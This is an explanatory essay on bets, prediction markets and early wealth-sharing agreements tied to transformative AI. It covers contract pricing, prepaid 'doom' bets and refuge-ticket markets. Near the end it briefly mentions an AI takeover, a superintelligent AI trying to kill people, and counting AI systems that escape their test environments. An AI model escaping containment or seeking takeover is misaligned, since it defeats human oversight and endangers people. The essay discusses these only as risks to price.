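# Bets, prediction markets and private agreements on the outcomes of transformative AI: how they could be designed and whether to permit them

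## What these bets and agreements are

In a bet or agreement on transformative AI, one party pays another depending on how the technology turns out. Some are wagers between acquaintances for as little as $100. Some are contracts that strangers trade on public exchanges. Others exist only as proposals, such as a treaty by which the United States and China would divide future resources before either knows which country will come out ahead. Unlike a bet on a horse race, all of them carry the risk that the winner will not be alive to collect, that the money will no longer buy much, or that the two sides will never agree on who won. Governments have to decide whether to permit such trades, and courts whether to enforce them, and a sensible answer depends a good deal on the particular trade.

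### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, introduced the definition in 2016. It sets a much higher bar than most people first assume. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, wrote that readers kept confusing it with the "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

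Some economists use a stricter definition. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, so that whoever deploys it can automate human labor completely. This differs slightly from Karnofsky's definition, since an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution could arrive while people still did many jobs, but the paper presents the two as if they were interchangeable. Two people who bet on "transformative AI" without choosing a definition could both claim to have won.

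Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI, which must also be widely useful in the economy. Growiec and colleagues cite several works that classify existing models as AGI, but they wrote in September 2026 that the economic transformation had not happened. Someone who had bet on "AGI by 2026" might therefore have a case for payment today, while someone who had bet on transformative AI by the same date would not.

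An intelligence explosion, one possible route to transformative AI, is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. It matters for contract design mainly because parties who would normally have decades to renegotiate a bad deal, or to notice that the other side was about to default, might have only months.

### How a contract pays

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar instruments, has called these "event contracts" since at least 2008. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes that neither the governing statute nor the agency's own regulations define the term. The contracts are usually based on a yes-or-no question. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event occurs before a deadline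 and nothing otherwise, and a "No" contract does the reverse.

Suppose a "Yes" contract that pays $1 if an AI milestone is reached trades at 30 cents. If the chance of the milestone is 30%, the contract pays 30 cents on average, so neither buyers nor sellers make money in the long run. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects an average payout of 40 cents and buys. Another, who thinks it is 20%, buys a "No" contract for about 70 cents and expects an average payout of 80. Their orders move the price until buying and selling pressure balance, which is why people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, likewise treats a 60-cent price as a 60% chance. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that participants set the price by buying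 and selling, whereas in legal sports gambling the gaming company controls the odds.

The reading assumes that a dollar is worth about the same to the trader whichever way the event goes. That is roughly true for most elections or football matches, but false for a contract on human extinction.

Private bettors tend to quote odds instead of prices. At odds of 4 to 1, one side stakes $1 against the other's $4 and breaks even if it wins one time in five. The philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people agreed on those odds in August 2026, in their *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), and described the implied probability as 20%, which is equivalent to a contract price of 20 cents.

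Every such trade also needs a resolution criterion, the written test that decides who has won, and usually an arbiter, the person, panel or AI system that applies the test. In one bet that runs to the end of 2044, Karnofsky wins $5,000 from the economist Bryan Caplan if AI has had certain dramatic effects on the world, one of them a large multiplication of world output. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms, under which Caplan judges whether it is plausible that the conditions came true, even though he would have to pay if they did. Two people who trust each other may be happy with that arrangement, but strangers with large sums at stake probably would not be.

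Counterparty risk is the chance that the other side cannot or will not pay. The standard remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes until the bet is settled. Escrow has a cost, since the money earns little or nothing while it is held, perhaps for decades. It also works only for money that already exists, so it cannot secure a promise to hand over part of a fortune that someone might acquire after an intelligence explosion.

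A trade can be judged ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, afterwards. A trader who pays 30 cents for a contract that she believes has a 40% chance of paying has made a good trade ex ante, by her own estimate, even though she expects to lose her 30 cents six times out of ten. A loss is therefore weak evidence that the trade was foolish, and anyone who wants to protect people from foolish trades has to look at what the traders knew when they signed.

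### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

People enter these trades for two quite different reasons, and much of the argument over whether to permit them turns on the difference. Here is a trade from disagreement:

Nora thinks there is a 40% chance that AI triples economic growth by 2035, and Pavel thinks there is a 20% chance. She pays him $30 now, and he promises to pay her $100 if it happens. Each expects to gain $10 on average.

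And here is a trade from shared uncertainty:

Ruth and her insurer agree that lightning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying her $300,000 house this year. She pays $450 for cover that costs the insurer $300 on average, because the loss would ruin her but hardly affect the insurer.

Nora and Pavel each expect to gain $10, but they cannot both be right. If the true chance is 30%, neither gains anything on average, and at any other figure one gains what the other loses. The combined $20 gain exists only in their beliefs. If they talked it over and agreed on a single estimate, they would no longer have a reason to trade.

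Ruth and the insurer already agree about the odds, so their estimates don't need to converge. She loses $150 on average, but she is still right to pay because she is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. The insurer doesn't need to be risk-averse because it covers thousands of houses. Both are better off ex ante, even though one of them will have paid out more than they got back by the end of the year.

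Unequal risk aversion is only one reason for such trades. Two equally cautious farmers can gain by pooling their harvests if their fields fail in different years. Money may also be more useful to someone in one future than in another, which economists call a state-dependent value of money. A philanthropist who funds AI safety work might think each dollar will do more good if AI progress is fast, and so might buy investments that do well in that case, even if their average return looks poor.

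The difference also affects what outsiders can learn from a price. Nora and Pavel's $30 lies between two honest estimates, so an onlooker can learn something about the probability from it. Ruth's premium, read the same way, implies a chance of 0.15% ($450 divided by $300,000), half as much again as the 0.1% that both parties believe. Public markets mix the two motives. The CFTC lists among the benefits of prediction markets that prices give information about the probability of events, and that traders can hedge, or insure themselves, against events that no ordinary financial product covers. A translator who expects to lose her living if AI passes the milestone might reasonably pay 30 cents for a contract that she thinks has only a 25% chance of paying out. An onlooker who sees the trade can't tell whether she is hedging or believes the chance is higher than 30%.

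### Four instruments

The arrangements that people have made or proposed fall into four groups.

Personal bets are wagers between a few named people, and they nearly always arise from disagreement. Examples include the MacAskill and Moll bet on growth and the bet in which Caplan (2017) paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, with Yudkowsky to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The sums are usually small relative to the importance of the subject. The bettors mostly get a public record of who believed what, on terms precise enough to show later who was wrong.

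Public markets offer standardized event contracts to anyone with an account. The two dominant ones are Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the CFTC, and Polymarket, whose largest exchange is offshore. Customers traded $39.7 billion on Kalshi and $36.2 billion on Polymarket in the year to February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sports made up about 87% of trading on Kalshi and 38% on Polymarket. The next largest categories included cryptocurrency, culture and politics, but not AI. The exchanges nevertheless have the systems to run AI contracts, and unlike private bets, they produce a price that journalists and officials can quote.

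Agreements to share future wealth would work more like insurance. Rivals who do not know which of them AI will enrich could promise each other a share of the gains, or a risk-averse person could give up part of a possible windfall in return for a guaranteed minimum. Forethought, a research organisation, argued for such deals in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) and said that none of them depends on the parties disagreeing about the odds.

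The same paper proposes agreements that depend on a moral or philosophical finding. One party might pay the other if long reflection, with the help of advanced AI, concludes that moral realism is roughly correct, and receive a payment if it concludes the opposite. Moral realism is the view that there are facts about right and wrong that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Two philosophers who disagreed about it could use the deal as a bet, but people who are equally unsure of the answer could also want it. If one of them would devote her wealth to doing good only if moral realism is true, and the other's plans do not depend on the question, then she has more use for money if realism is true. He can agree to pay her in that case, in return for a payment from her if it is false.

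The last two groups, agreements to share wealth and agreements on a finding, are early agreements. The parties sign them before an intelligence explosion or near its start, and the payments depend on how things turn out.

### Why early agreements are "early or never"

No insurer would sell Ruth cover for a house that has already burned down, and she would not pay for last year's cover once she knew that lightning had not struck. She and an insurer can trade only while both outcomes are still possible. Forethought applies the same reasoning to wealth after an intelligence explosion.

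Suppose two rival firms each have an even chance of winning a market worth $10 million, and the loser gets nothing. If they agree in advance to split the prize, each is certain to get $5 million, which any owner who dislikes risk will prefer. If they wait until one firm has a 90% chance, that firm's expected winnings are $9 million, so its owners will reject an even split unless they are very cautious, and the weaker firm will have to settle for much less. Once one firm has won, it has no selfish reason to sign. An agreement that depends on a moral finding fails in the same way if it is left until after the finding, because the person who would have to pay has no motive to take on the debt.

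Ordinary bets also have to be made before the result is known, but missing one matters little. Nora expects to gain only because she thinks Pavel is mistaken, and they can bet on something else next year. Missing the chance to insure leaves somebody exposed to a loss that both sides could have reduced, and if an intelligence explosion fixes the distribution of wealth for a very long time, no later agreement will make up for the loss.

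"Never" is still a little strong, because a winner might share out of generosity or because the losers can make trouble. But the losers would then be relying on a gift or on whatever bargaining power they have left. The deadline may also be less sharp for moral questions than for wealth, since philosophers have argued over some of them for centuries without settling them. Forethought thinks it plausible that AI will resolve long-running moral questions within a few years, in which case people would soon lose the chance to make these agreements too. If AI does not resolve them, people could keep making the agreements, but they would never pay out.

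## Bets that humanity will not survive

Suppose two people bet $100 at even odds on whether AI will have killed everyone by 2030. If it hasn't, the pessimist pays. If it has, nobody is alive to pay or collect the $100. The pessimist can only lose, so taking that side makes no sense, even for someone sure of extinction. Ordinary insurance doesn't help either. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk and impatience, concludes that individuals cannot hedge against this risk.

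In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if humanity has survived. A pessimist who turns out to be right has had the use of the money. Econlib (2012), an economics website, published an early version, calling it an "uninsurance policy" because the seller collects a premium at the start and pays out only if things go well. In its example, someone who receives $1 now promises to repay $2 in twelve years if she can put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if she can't.

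### The bets people have made

The best-known prepaid bet is Caplan's $100 wager with Yudkowsky, from January 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by Caplan, sets out the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky must repay Caplan unless "nonaligned" AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date, but survivors in a mineshaft would not be enough. He also wins if everything looks normal, even if someone argues that we all live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir only if the heir has inherited more than $200 from him.

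Vasco Grilo wanted to use a bet to raise money for farmed animals. He had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that helping farmed animals did more good, and he put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He looked for someone very worried about AI and found Greg Colbourn, an investor who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo (2024) reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or a charity of Grilo's choice in January 2028. The posted terms had not changed as of August 2026.

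Colbourn has since made at least two more such deals. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes one from March 2025, in which the poster bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people are alive on each date. Caplan announced the other deal in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), posted on his blog, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. He says that he paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan adds that nobody else had tried to make the bet with him since 2017, but Colbourn said in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan, without success.

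| Optimist and pessimist | Start | Paid at the start | Repaid if people survive (before inflation) | Implied real interest rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | January 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% |
| bruce and Colbourn | March 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% |
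| Caplan and Colbourn | April 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 21% |

### A prepaid bet is a loan

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage would also not have to be repaid if the world ended. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* makes the same point by showing that exchanging $100 now for $200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year, with no payments due until the end of the term.

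The last column of the table comes from the same calculation. If the pessimist receives X now and repays R after T years, the real interest rate r satisfies X(1 + r)^T = R, which gives

r = (R/X)^(1/T) − 1.

Yudkowsky repays double after just under 13 years, and 2^(1/13) is about 1.055, so he pays 5.5% a year above inflation. Grilo counted 3.67 years from his payment to Colbourn's repayment, and 2^(1/3.67) is about 1.21, or 21% a year. Both men repay double, but Colbourn pays almost four times Yudkowsky's interest rate. From the start, Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky.

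Someone who accepts €10,000 now and promises to pay back €20,000 if humanity survives would break even on average, ignoring interest, if the chance of extinction were 50%. Accepting these terms suggests that the person thinks the chance is at least that high, but does not prove it.

But the pessimist could also borrow the €10,000 from a bank. If she puts the probability of extinction at p, her expected repayment under the bet is (1 − p) × €20,000, because she repays only if people survive. The same is true of a bank loan, so at a real annual interest rate r, her expected repayment is (1 − p) × €10,000 × (1 + r)^3.67. Both amounts contain the factor (1 − p), so which is smaller doesn't depend on p. The bet is cheaper if the bank charges more than 21% a year, and more expensive if it charges less.

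If the bank charges 8%, she would owe it about €13,300. If she thinks extinction is 90% likely, the bet costs her €2,000 on average and the loan €1,330. If she thinks it is 1% likely, the figures are €19,800 and about €13,100. She should choose the bank in both cases. The optimist's choice between the bet and a bond works the same way, because neither pays him if everyone is dead.

Her estimate of p does affect how much she should want to borrow in total, from whoever lends most cheaply. If enough people expected to die soon and borrowed accordingly, interest rates would rise throughout the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that expecting transformative AI soon should raise real rates, whether people expect it to go well or badly, and that 30- to 50-year rates are low. They conclude that either investors think transformative AI is far off, or markets are badly wrong and philanthropists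 should borrow while rates are low. Whether or not they are right, the bond market is a better place to look for beliefs about doom than the terms of a wager between two people.

The cancellation depends on assumptions that real bets don't always meet. One is that the pessimist can borrow elsewhere. If she can't, she has to choose between €10,000 now and nothing, and her choice depends on p, her impatience and what she expects to earn on the money. Colbourn said he expected his investments to more than double in futures where people survive. If so, he would profit from the deal even if there were no chance of doom.

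The other assumption is that the bet and the loan must be repaid in the same futures. After a catastrophe that killed nine-tenths of humanity, Colbourn would owe bruce nothing, but a surviving bank might still want its money. The difference is far larger in a much older bet. A reader who commented under Caplan's post said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world was *not* destroyed. No bank offers a loan repayable only under those conditions. A borrower paying 3% interest would owe only about $24 after 30 years, but would owe it whether or not such an AI had been built. Taking the $10 on Yudkowsky's terms therefore makes financial sense only for someone who thinks that, if people survive, the chance of such an AI having been built is below about 2.4%. If Yudkowsky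 took the terms seriously, his acceptance is some evidence of what he believed.

He said in the comments that the 2017 bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. He explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to make use of Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival.

### Locking the money up, or spending it

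Even a prepaid bet with good terms may be of little use to the pessimist if she has to keep enough money to repay it. Yudkowsky has made this objection, and several people repeated it in comments on Grilo's post.

Ingrid has €30,000 and expects the world to end in 2027. Without a bet, she can spend all €30,000 before then. If she takes €10,000 from an optimist and puts €20,000 in escrow for the repayment, she has only €20,000 left to spend.

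The bet has made the person betting on extinction poorer during the only years she expects to have, and if she is right, nobody will ever get to use the money in escrow. Some forms of security are worse. Colbourn looked into automatic blockchain contracts and found that he would have to lock up far more than he owed in case the price of his cryptocurrency fell.

Colbourn replied that he isn't Ingrid. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years, so he planned to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, and locking up some of it would cost him little. That is a fair answer for someone with moderate odds, but a person with spare savings could give €10,000 of them to PauseAI and owe nothing. Colbourn seems not to have done this because he expects high returns on his investments, and to that extent he is betting on how well they perform.

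If the pessimist spends the money instead, the optimist has to worry about default. The more certain the pessimist is of doom, the less reason she has to save, so the people most eager to take the bet are also the worst credit risks. A commenter under Grilo's post argued that true believers should spend everything and repair any damage to their reputation if the world survived. Colbourn rejected this, saying that people who burn the commons for short-term gain had got humanity into this mess, and that he valued his reputation more than the sums at stake.

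Grilo calculated what share of the repayment he had to expect for the bet to be worth making. He would otherwise have kept the €10,000 in a global stock fund, which he expected to return 5% a year above inflation, giving him about €12,000 after 3.67 years. Colbourn owed €20,000, so Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of it (12,000 divided by 20,000). He expected 90%, a return of about 17% a year. Since he considered extinction almost impossible, practically all of the missing 10% came from doubt that Colbourn would pay. The charitable purpose of the bet reassured him, because he thought someone borrowing to do good was more likely to pay.

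A grace period would ease the conflict a little. If the debt were due a year after the deadline, Ingrid could spend everything by the end of 2027 and then earn the money to repay. But the optimist would be relying on her future wages, and AI might be doing her job by then. Collateral could also help, if courts would enforce the claim.

### Why not go to a bank?

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Grilo's post, thought that Colbourn had made a bad deal, because Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and repaid around €15,000 four years later. Stein-Perlman wrote that the market for this bet is just the market for four-year personal loans.

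Colbourn answered that banks turned him down because he had no stable income, regardless of his assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he might lose his collateral. This is only a partial defense, because even at 15% throughout he would have owed about €16,700 after 3.67 years, less than the €20,000 plus inflation he owes Grilo. But Grilo asked for no collateral, and unsecured credit normally costs more.

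Colbourn mainly wanted to show publicly how serious he was, and hoped to embarrass people who dismissed the risk but would not bet on their view. He said he would rather have bet against an "accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, than against a fellow member of the effective altruism movement. The sum had to be large because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet. He also believed that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as the same money in 2028.

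Some readers objected that if people accept poor financial terms for the publicity, and present the bet as a sober judgment of the odds, onlookers can no longer tell what they believe. Colbourn replied that he did not expect to lose money. But on his own account, he also valued the publicity, the donation, the hoped-for investment returns and the chance of never having to repay, so no one can work out his probability from the terms. The bet is decent evidence that he is sincere, since he has put real money and his name behind it, but poor evidence that he thinks the chance of extinction is 50% rather than 20%. Readers know this only because he was open about his motives, and another bettor might not be.

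### Betting on policy instead

The pessimist could instead bet on events that make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers or a serious agreement between Washington and Beijing on advanced AI. She would win money if the policy were adopted, when she expects to have time to use it, and lose money if it failed, when she expects to die sooner. The other side of the bet could be anyone who disagrees with her about the policy's chances, whatever they think about extinction.

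Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes costs 20 cents, and the pessimist agrees that the chance is 20%. She thinks she has an 80% chance of surviving if it passes and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and she cares about money only in futures where she survives. She gains 80 cents in 16% of futures (20% × 80%), an average gain of 12.8 cents. She loses 20 cents in 32% of futures (80% × 40%), an average loss of 6.4 cents. The contract is worth buying for her even though its price matches her own estimate of the moratorium's chances, and she would pay up to 33 cents for it. Someone who read 33 cents as a 33% probability would overestimate those chances.

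A pessimist betting on AI policy has to judge when money will be most useful to her. If she wants to live comfortably, she may be right to bet that a moratorium will pass, though well-behaved superintelligent AI might make most goods so cheap that her winnings would hardly matter. The choice is harder if she wants to fund AI safety work. If excellent policies pass, the danger may be largely over and more money would add little. If nothing comes close to passing, money may come too late to help. It might be most useful in between, when a decent law passes but leaves work to do, or fails by a few votes. She would therefore have to guess whether passing a given policy would make money more or less useful before choosing a side. Until the market settles, a bet on the moratorium also ties up money she could have spent campaigning for it, and it gives whoever takes the other side a financial reason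 to block it.

### "Put your money where your mouth is"

Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that doomers obviously would if they took their own view seriously. The economist Tyler Cowen has similarly challenged people who expect catastrophe to bet that share prices will fall, or to buy assets that gain when markets swing wildly.

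How much a pessimist should borrow depends on how likely she thinks extinction is. If she sees a 20% chance of it within four years and borrows for that long at a real rate of 8%, she will owe $136 for each $100 if people survive, or about $109 on average. That average is equivalent to a rate of about 2% a year, but it gives her little reason to borrow massively, because she still has an 80% chance of having to repay in full. If she puts the chance of extinction at 90%, her average repayment falls below $14 and Caplan's argument looks much stronger. Even then, she might not want to accept a 10% chance of surviving and being ruined. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on this challenge, argued that if the universe had a 95% chance of vanishing overnight, you would still plan for the other 5%, because your savings would matter only if it survived.

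Cowen's trades are hard to time. Someone who bets on a crash in 2028 loses if AI produces a boom that year and a disaster in 2032. Funds that profit from market swings tend to lose value while their owners wait, and one lost about 90% in roughly five years. The trader also needs other investors to become frightened early enough for the trader to collect and spend the money before the disaster.

*You can't really bet on doom* offers a more ordinary explanation for why people with alarming beliefs live normally, which is that most of us do what our friends and colleagues do. According to the essay, people who learn that they are about to die don't alter their finances much, apart from medical costs and moderate changes in giving, investing and spending, yet nobody concludes that they doubt the diagnosis. Conspicuous eccentricity also makes it harder to persuade officials, since a funder may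 not listen to someone who has cashed in a pension to pay for a farewell trip.

Some pessimists act on their beliefs in small ways. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that his beliefs about AI are why his family has not paid off its student loans, and why he financed a car over as long a period as possible when he could have paid cash. Pessimists are only partly responsible for the small number of prepaid bets. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, and several people under Grilo's post volunteered to take the other side, one of them for a six-figure sum. The need for a way to guarantee that Colbourn would pay held up the deals he was discussing.

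A refusal to bet is weak evidence that someone is insincere and no evidence that they are wrong. Challenging someone to bet is fairest when they make an extreme claim about the near future. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. He may have had a good answer, but he should have given it to his audience. *You can't really bet on doom* recommends that people in his position bet on milestones along the way, such as a sharp rise in unemployment. Both sides should still be alive to settle such a bet, and neither could get an equivalent deal from a bank.

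## What a market price means when money may lose its value

The pessimist gave the moratorium only a 20% chance, but it made sense that she would pay 33 cents for a contract on it, because she expected to have more use for money if the moratorium passed. The same reasoning gives a formula for any event contract.

Let p be a trader's probability that the event happens, and q the price of a contract that pays $1 if it does. An extra dollar is worth m1 to her if the event happens and m0 if it doesn't. Buying one contract gains her 1 − q dollars with probability p and loses her q dollars with probability 1 − p. She is indifferent when the two balance, after weighting each by what a dollar is worth to her at the time:

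p(1 − q)·m1 = (1 − p)q·m0

Solving for q gives

q = p·m1 / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0).

If m1 equals m0, the price equals the probability. Otherwise it doesn't. Nora, who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI triples economic growth by 2035, might expect a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to her if it does. Her indifference price is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 6 cents. If the contract traded at 10 cents she would bet against it, even though she thinks the event is four times as likely as the price suggests. (The formula is for small stakes. A large enough win would itself change what the next dollar is worth.)

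An onlooker can't infer p from the price alone. Traders who are indifferent at about 6 cents might put the chance at 6% and expect money to keep its value. They might also put the chance at 40% and expect a dollar to be worth a tenth as much if the event happens, or at 87% and expect a hundredth as much.

### Extinction, abundance and scarce money

| What the event brings | Worth of a dollar, relative to no event | Indifference price at a 40% belief |
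|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 cents |
| Abundance | 1/10 | 6 cents |
| No change in the value of money | 1 | 40 cents |
| Lost wages, or capital that buys more | 3 | 67 cents |

For extinction, m1 is zero, so the indifference price is zero whether the trader puts the chance at 1% or 99%. A low price on such a contract is therefore not evidence that extinction is unlikely. Anyone who pays a positive price has another reason, such as getting publicity or hoping to resell the contract.

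Abundance reduces the value of money more gradually. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already spends, so it falls to one-tenth for someone who becomes ten times richer, as in the table. Another common assumption is that it is inversely proportional to the square of spending. In that case it falls to one-hundredth, and Nora's price drops below one cent.

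Money can also become more valuable. If AI does Nora's job and she has to live on her savings, each dollar will matter more to her than it does now. A dollar of capital might also hire AI workers that do what $3 of human labor used to do. If a dollar would be worth three times as much to her when the contract pays out as when it doesn't, she would pay up to 67 cents for a contract that she thinks has a 40% chance of paying out. A translator in that position and an AI shareholder who expects to be ten times richer if it pays out could agree on those odds and still trade at any price between 6 and 67 cents, and both would expect to be better off.

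### The cost of waiting

Even a trader who expects money to keep its value has to consider what else he could do with it. Suppose Pavel thinks AI has a 30% chance of reaching some milestone within four years. He could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest.

Over four years, each dollar invested elsewhere would grow to about $1.22. A "Yes" contract pays Pavel 30 cents on average, so he should pay at most 24.7 cents for it (0.30 / 1.05^4). A "No" contract pays 70 cents on average, so he should pay at most 57.6 cents for it, and he buys it only if "Yes" costs 42.4 cents or more. If "Yes" costs between about 25 and 42 cents, he buys neither contract.

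If every trader agreed with Pavel, the price could stay anywhere in that band and nobody would have a reason to correct it. Whatever the trader believes, the band is 18 cents wide for a four-year contract, 39 cents for ten years and 62 cents for twenty. If the four-year contract cost 33 cents, only people who put the chance above 40% or below 19% would trade.

Exchanges can narrow the band by paying interest. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to US customers whose average monthly balance is at least $250, though it can change the rate at any time. At 3.5%, Pavel's band would shrink to roughly 28 to 34 cents. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, advertised 3.13% on the market value of its forecast contracts. Polymarket has offered 4%, but only on a short list of political markets, such as the 2028 US presidential election. The list includes no AI markets, so a trader with a long-dated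 AI contract on Polymarket would face the whole band.

Ed Kaim, who founded a trading-software company, gives an example in Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*. A contract on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl traded at about 8.5 cents on Kalshi and 10.5 cents on Polymarket, which paid no interest on money held in the contract. Someone who trusted Kalshi's price could buy "No" on Polymarket for 89.5 cents and expect to gain 2 cents after nine months. The same money in US government debt would have earned about 3 cents, so the error was not worth correcting. Kaim also says that trading in such markets is thin because they pay no interest. That is probably part of the explanation, though presidential elections would attract more money than most subjects whatever the interest rate.

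In September 2026 Kalshi asked the CFTC for permission to lend customers money for trading. The request excluded sports, culture and "mentions", which are bets on what somebody will say, according to *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026). Bets on AI milestones could therefore qualify. But a loan reduces the cost of waiting for a bet to pay out only if its interest rate is lower than the return the trader could earn elsewhere, and for most people it won't be.

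### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to bet on catastrophe without relying on money to keep its value. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he suggested trading tickets for a place in a disaster shelter on a given date, because they would stay useful until as close to the end as possible. He imagined a refuge in a mine, stocked with years of food and power and opened every six months for supplies and new residents. The residents would include forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs with tickets.

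The price of a refuge ticket should rise with the risk of disaster, but it would also rise if people became richer or interest rates fell. In Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson proposes pairing each refuge with a resort, a cheap hotel nearby that is equally plain but offers little protection. Traders would swap one kind of ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would indicate the risk of disaster. If a change in interest rates doubled the dollar price of both, this ratio would stay the same.

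Suppose a refuge ticket trades for three resort tickets, and people would value a place in the refuge during a disaster as much as 1,000 ordinary stays. The extra two tickets then imply a disaster risk of about 0.2% on that date (2 divided by 1,000). Because nobody knows how many ordinary stays a place in the refuge would really be worth, changes in the ratio are more informative than its level. Hanson acknowledges that the correction for wealth is also rough. People who become much richer will probably pay more to survive but not much more for a cheap hotel room, so the ratio could rise with no change in the danger.

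Hanson wanted the tickets mainly for policy advice. A ticket can be made valid only if a government adopts a certain policy by a certain date. Suppose a refuge ticket trades for two resort tickets when both are valid only if a moratorium on AI data centers passes, and for four when both are valid only if it fails. Traders then expect less danger in futures where the moratorium passes. This doesn't necessarily mean they expect the moratorium to reduce the danger, since a government might pass one only after a frightening accident.

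The scheme has a bigger problem with AI. A refuge ticket is valuable because the refuge raises its holder's chance of surviving. A refuge might do that in a pandemic that somebody engineers with AI's help, or in a nuclear war that AI sets off, but not against a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone and can reach people underground. For that catastrophe, a place in the mine is worth no more than a room in the hotel, so the ratio stays at one however likely the catastrophe becomes. Conditional tickets could even be misleading, by favoring a policy that makes pandemics less likely and an AI takeover more likely.

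Stuart Armstrong doubts that such markets would work well even for disasters that people can survive. He points out in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that a trader who overestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe loses money steadily, while one who underestimates it loses nothing until the catastrophe happens. If the true risk is 1% a year, a trader who treats it as zero has a 60% chance of going fifty years without a loss, growing richer and moving the price toward his own view. Even after a disaster, he loses money only if the refuges honor their tickets and people outside fare worse.

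Armstrong would rather have markets in near misses, such as nuclear and biotech accidents, which happen often enough that traders lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. For AI, traders might bet on how many systems escape from their test environments each year. This market would probably be well calibrated about escapes, but someone would still have to judge how an escape relates to a catastrophe, and the count could rise just because companies started looking harder for escapes.

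### Mortgages, shares and options

Most people who want to bet on transformative AI can do so without an event contract. A homeowner with a $300,000 interest-only mortgage, who repays the principal at the end of the term, already has such a position. Extinction would cancel her debt, as it would in a prepaid bet. If AI brought abundance, she could repay the loan with dollars she would hardly miss. But if she lost her job to AI and money became scarce, repaying would be far harder than she expected when she signed.

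AI shares, by contrast, may pay most when their owner has lost her wages and money is worth more to her. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explores this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). AI agents wrote all of the paper except its preface. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. Under the paper's assumption about risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Investors who fear that outcome will pay a high price for AI shares as insurance. If the chance of such an advance is 1% in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares.

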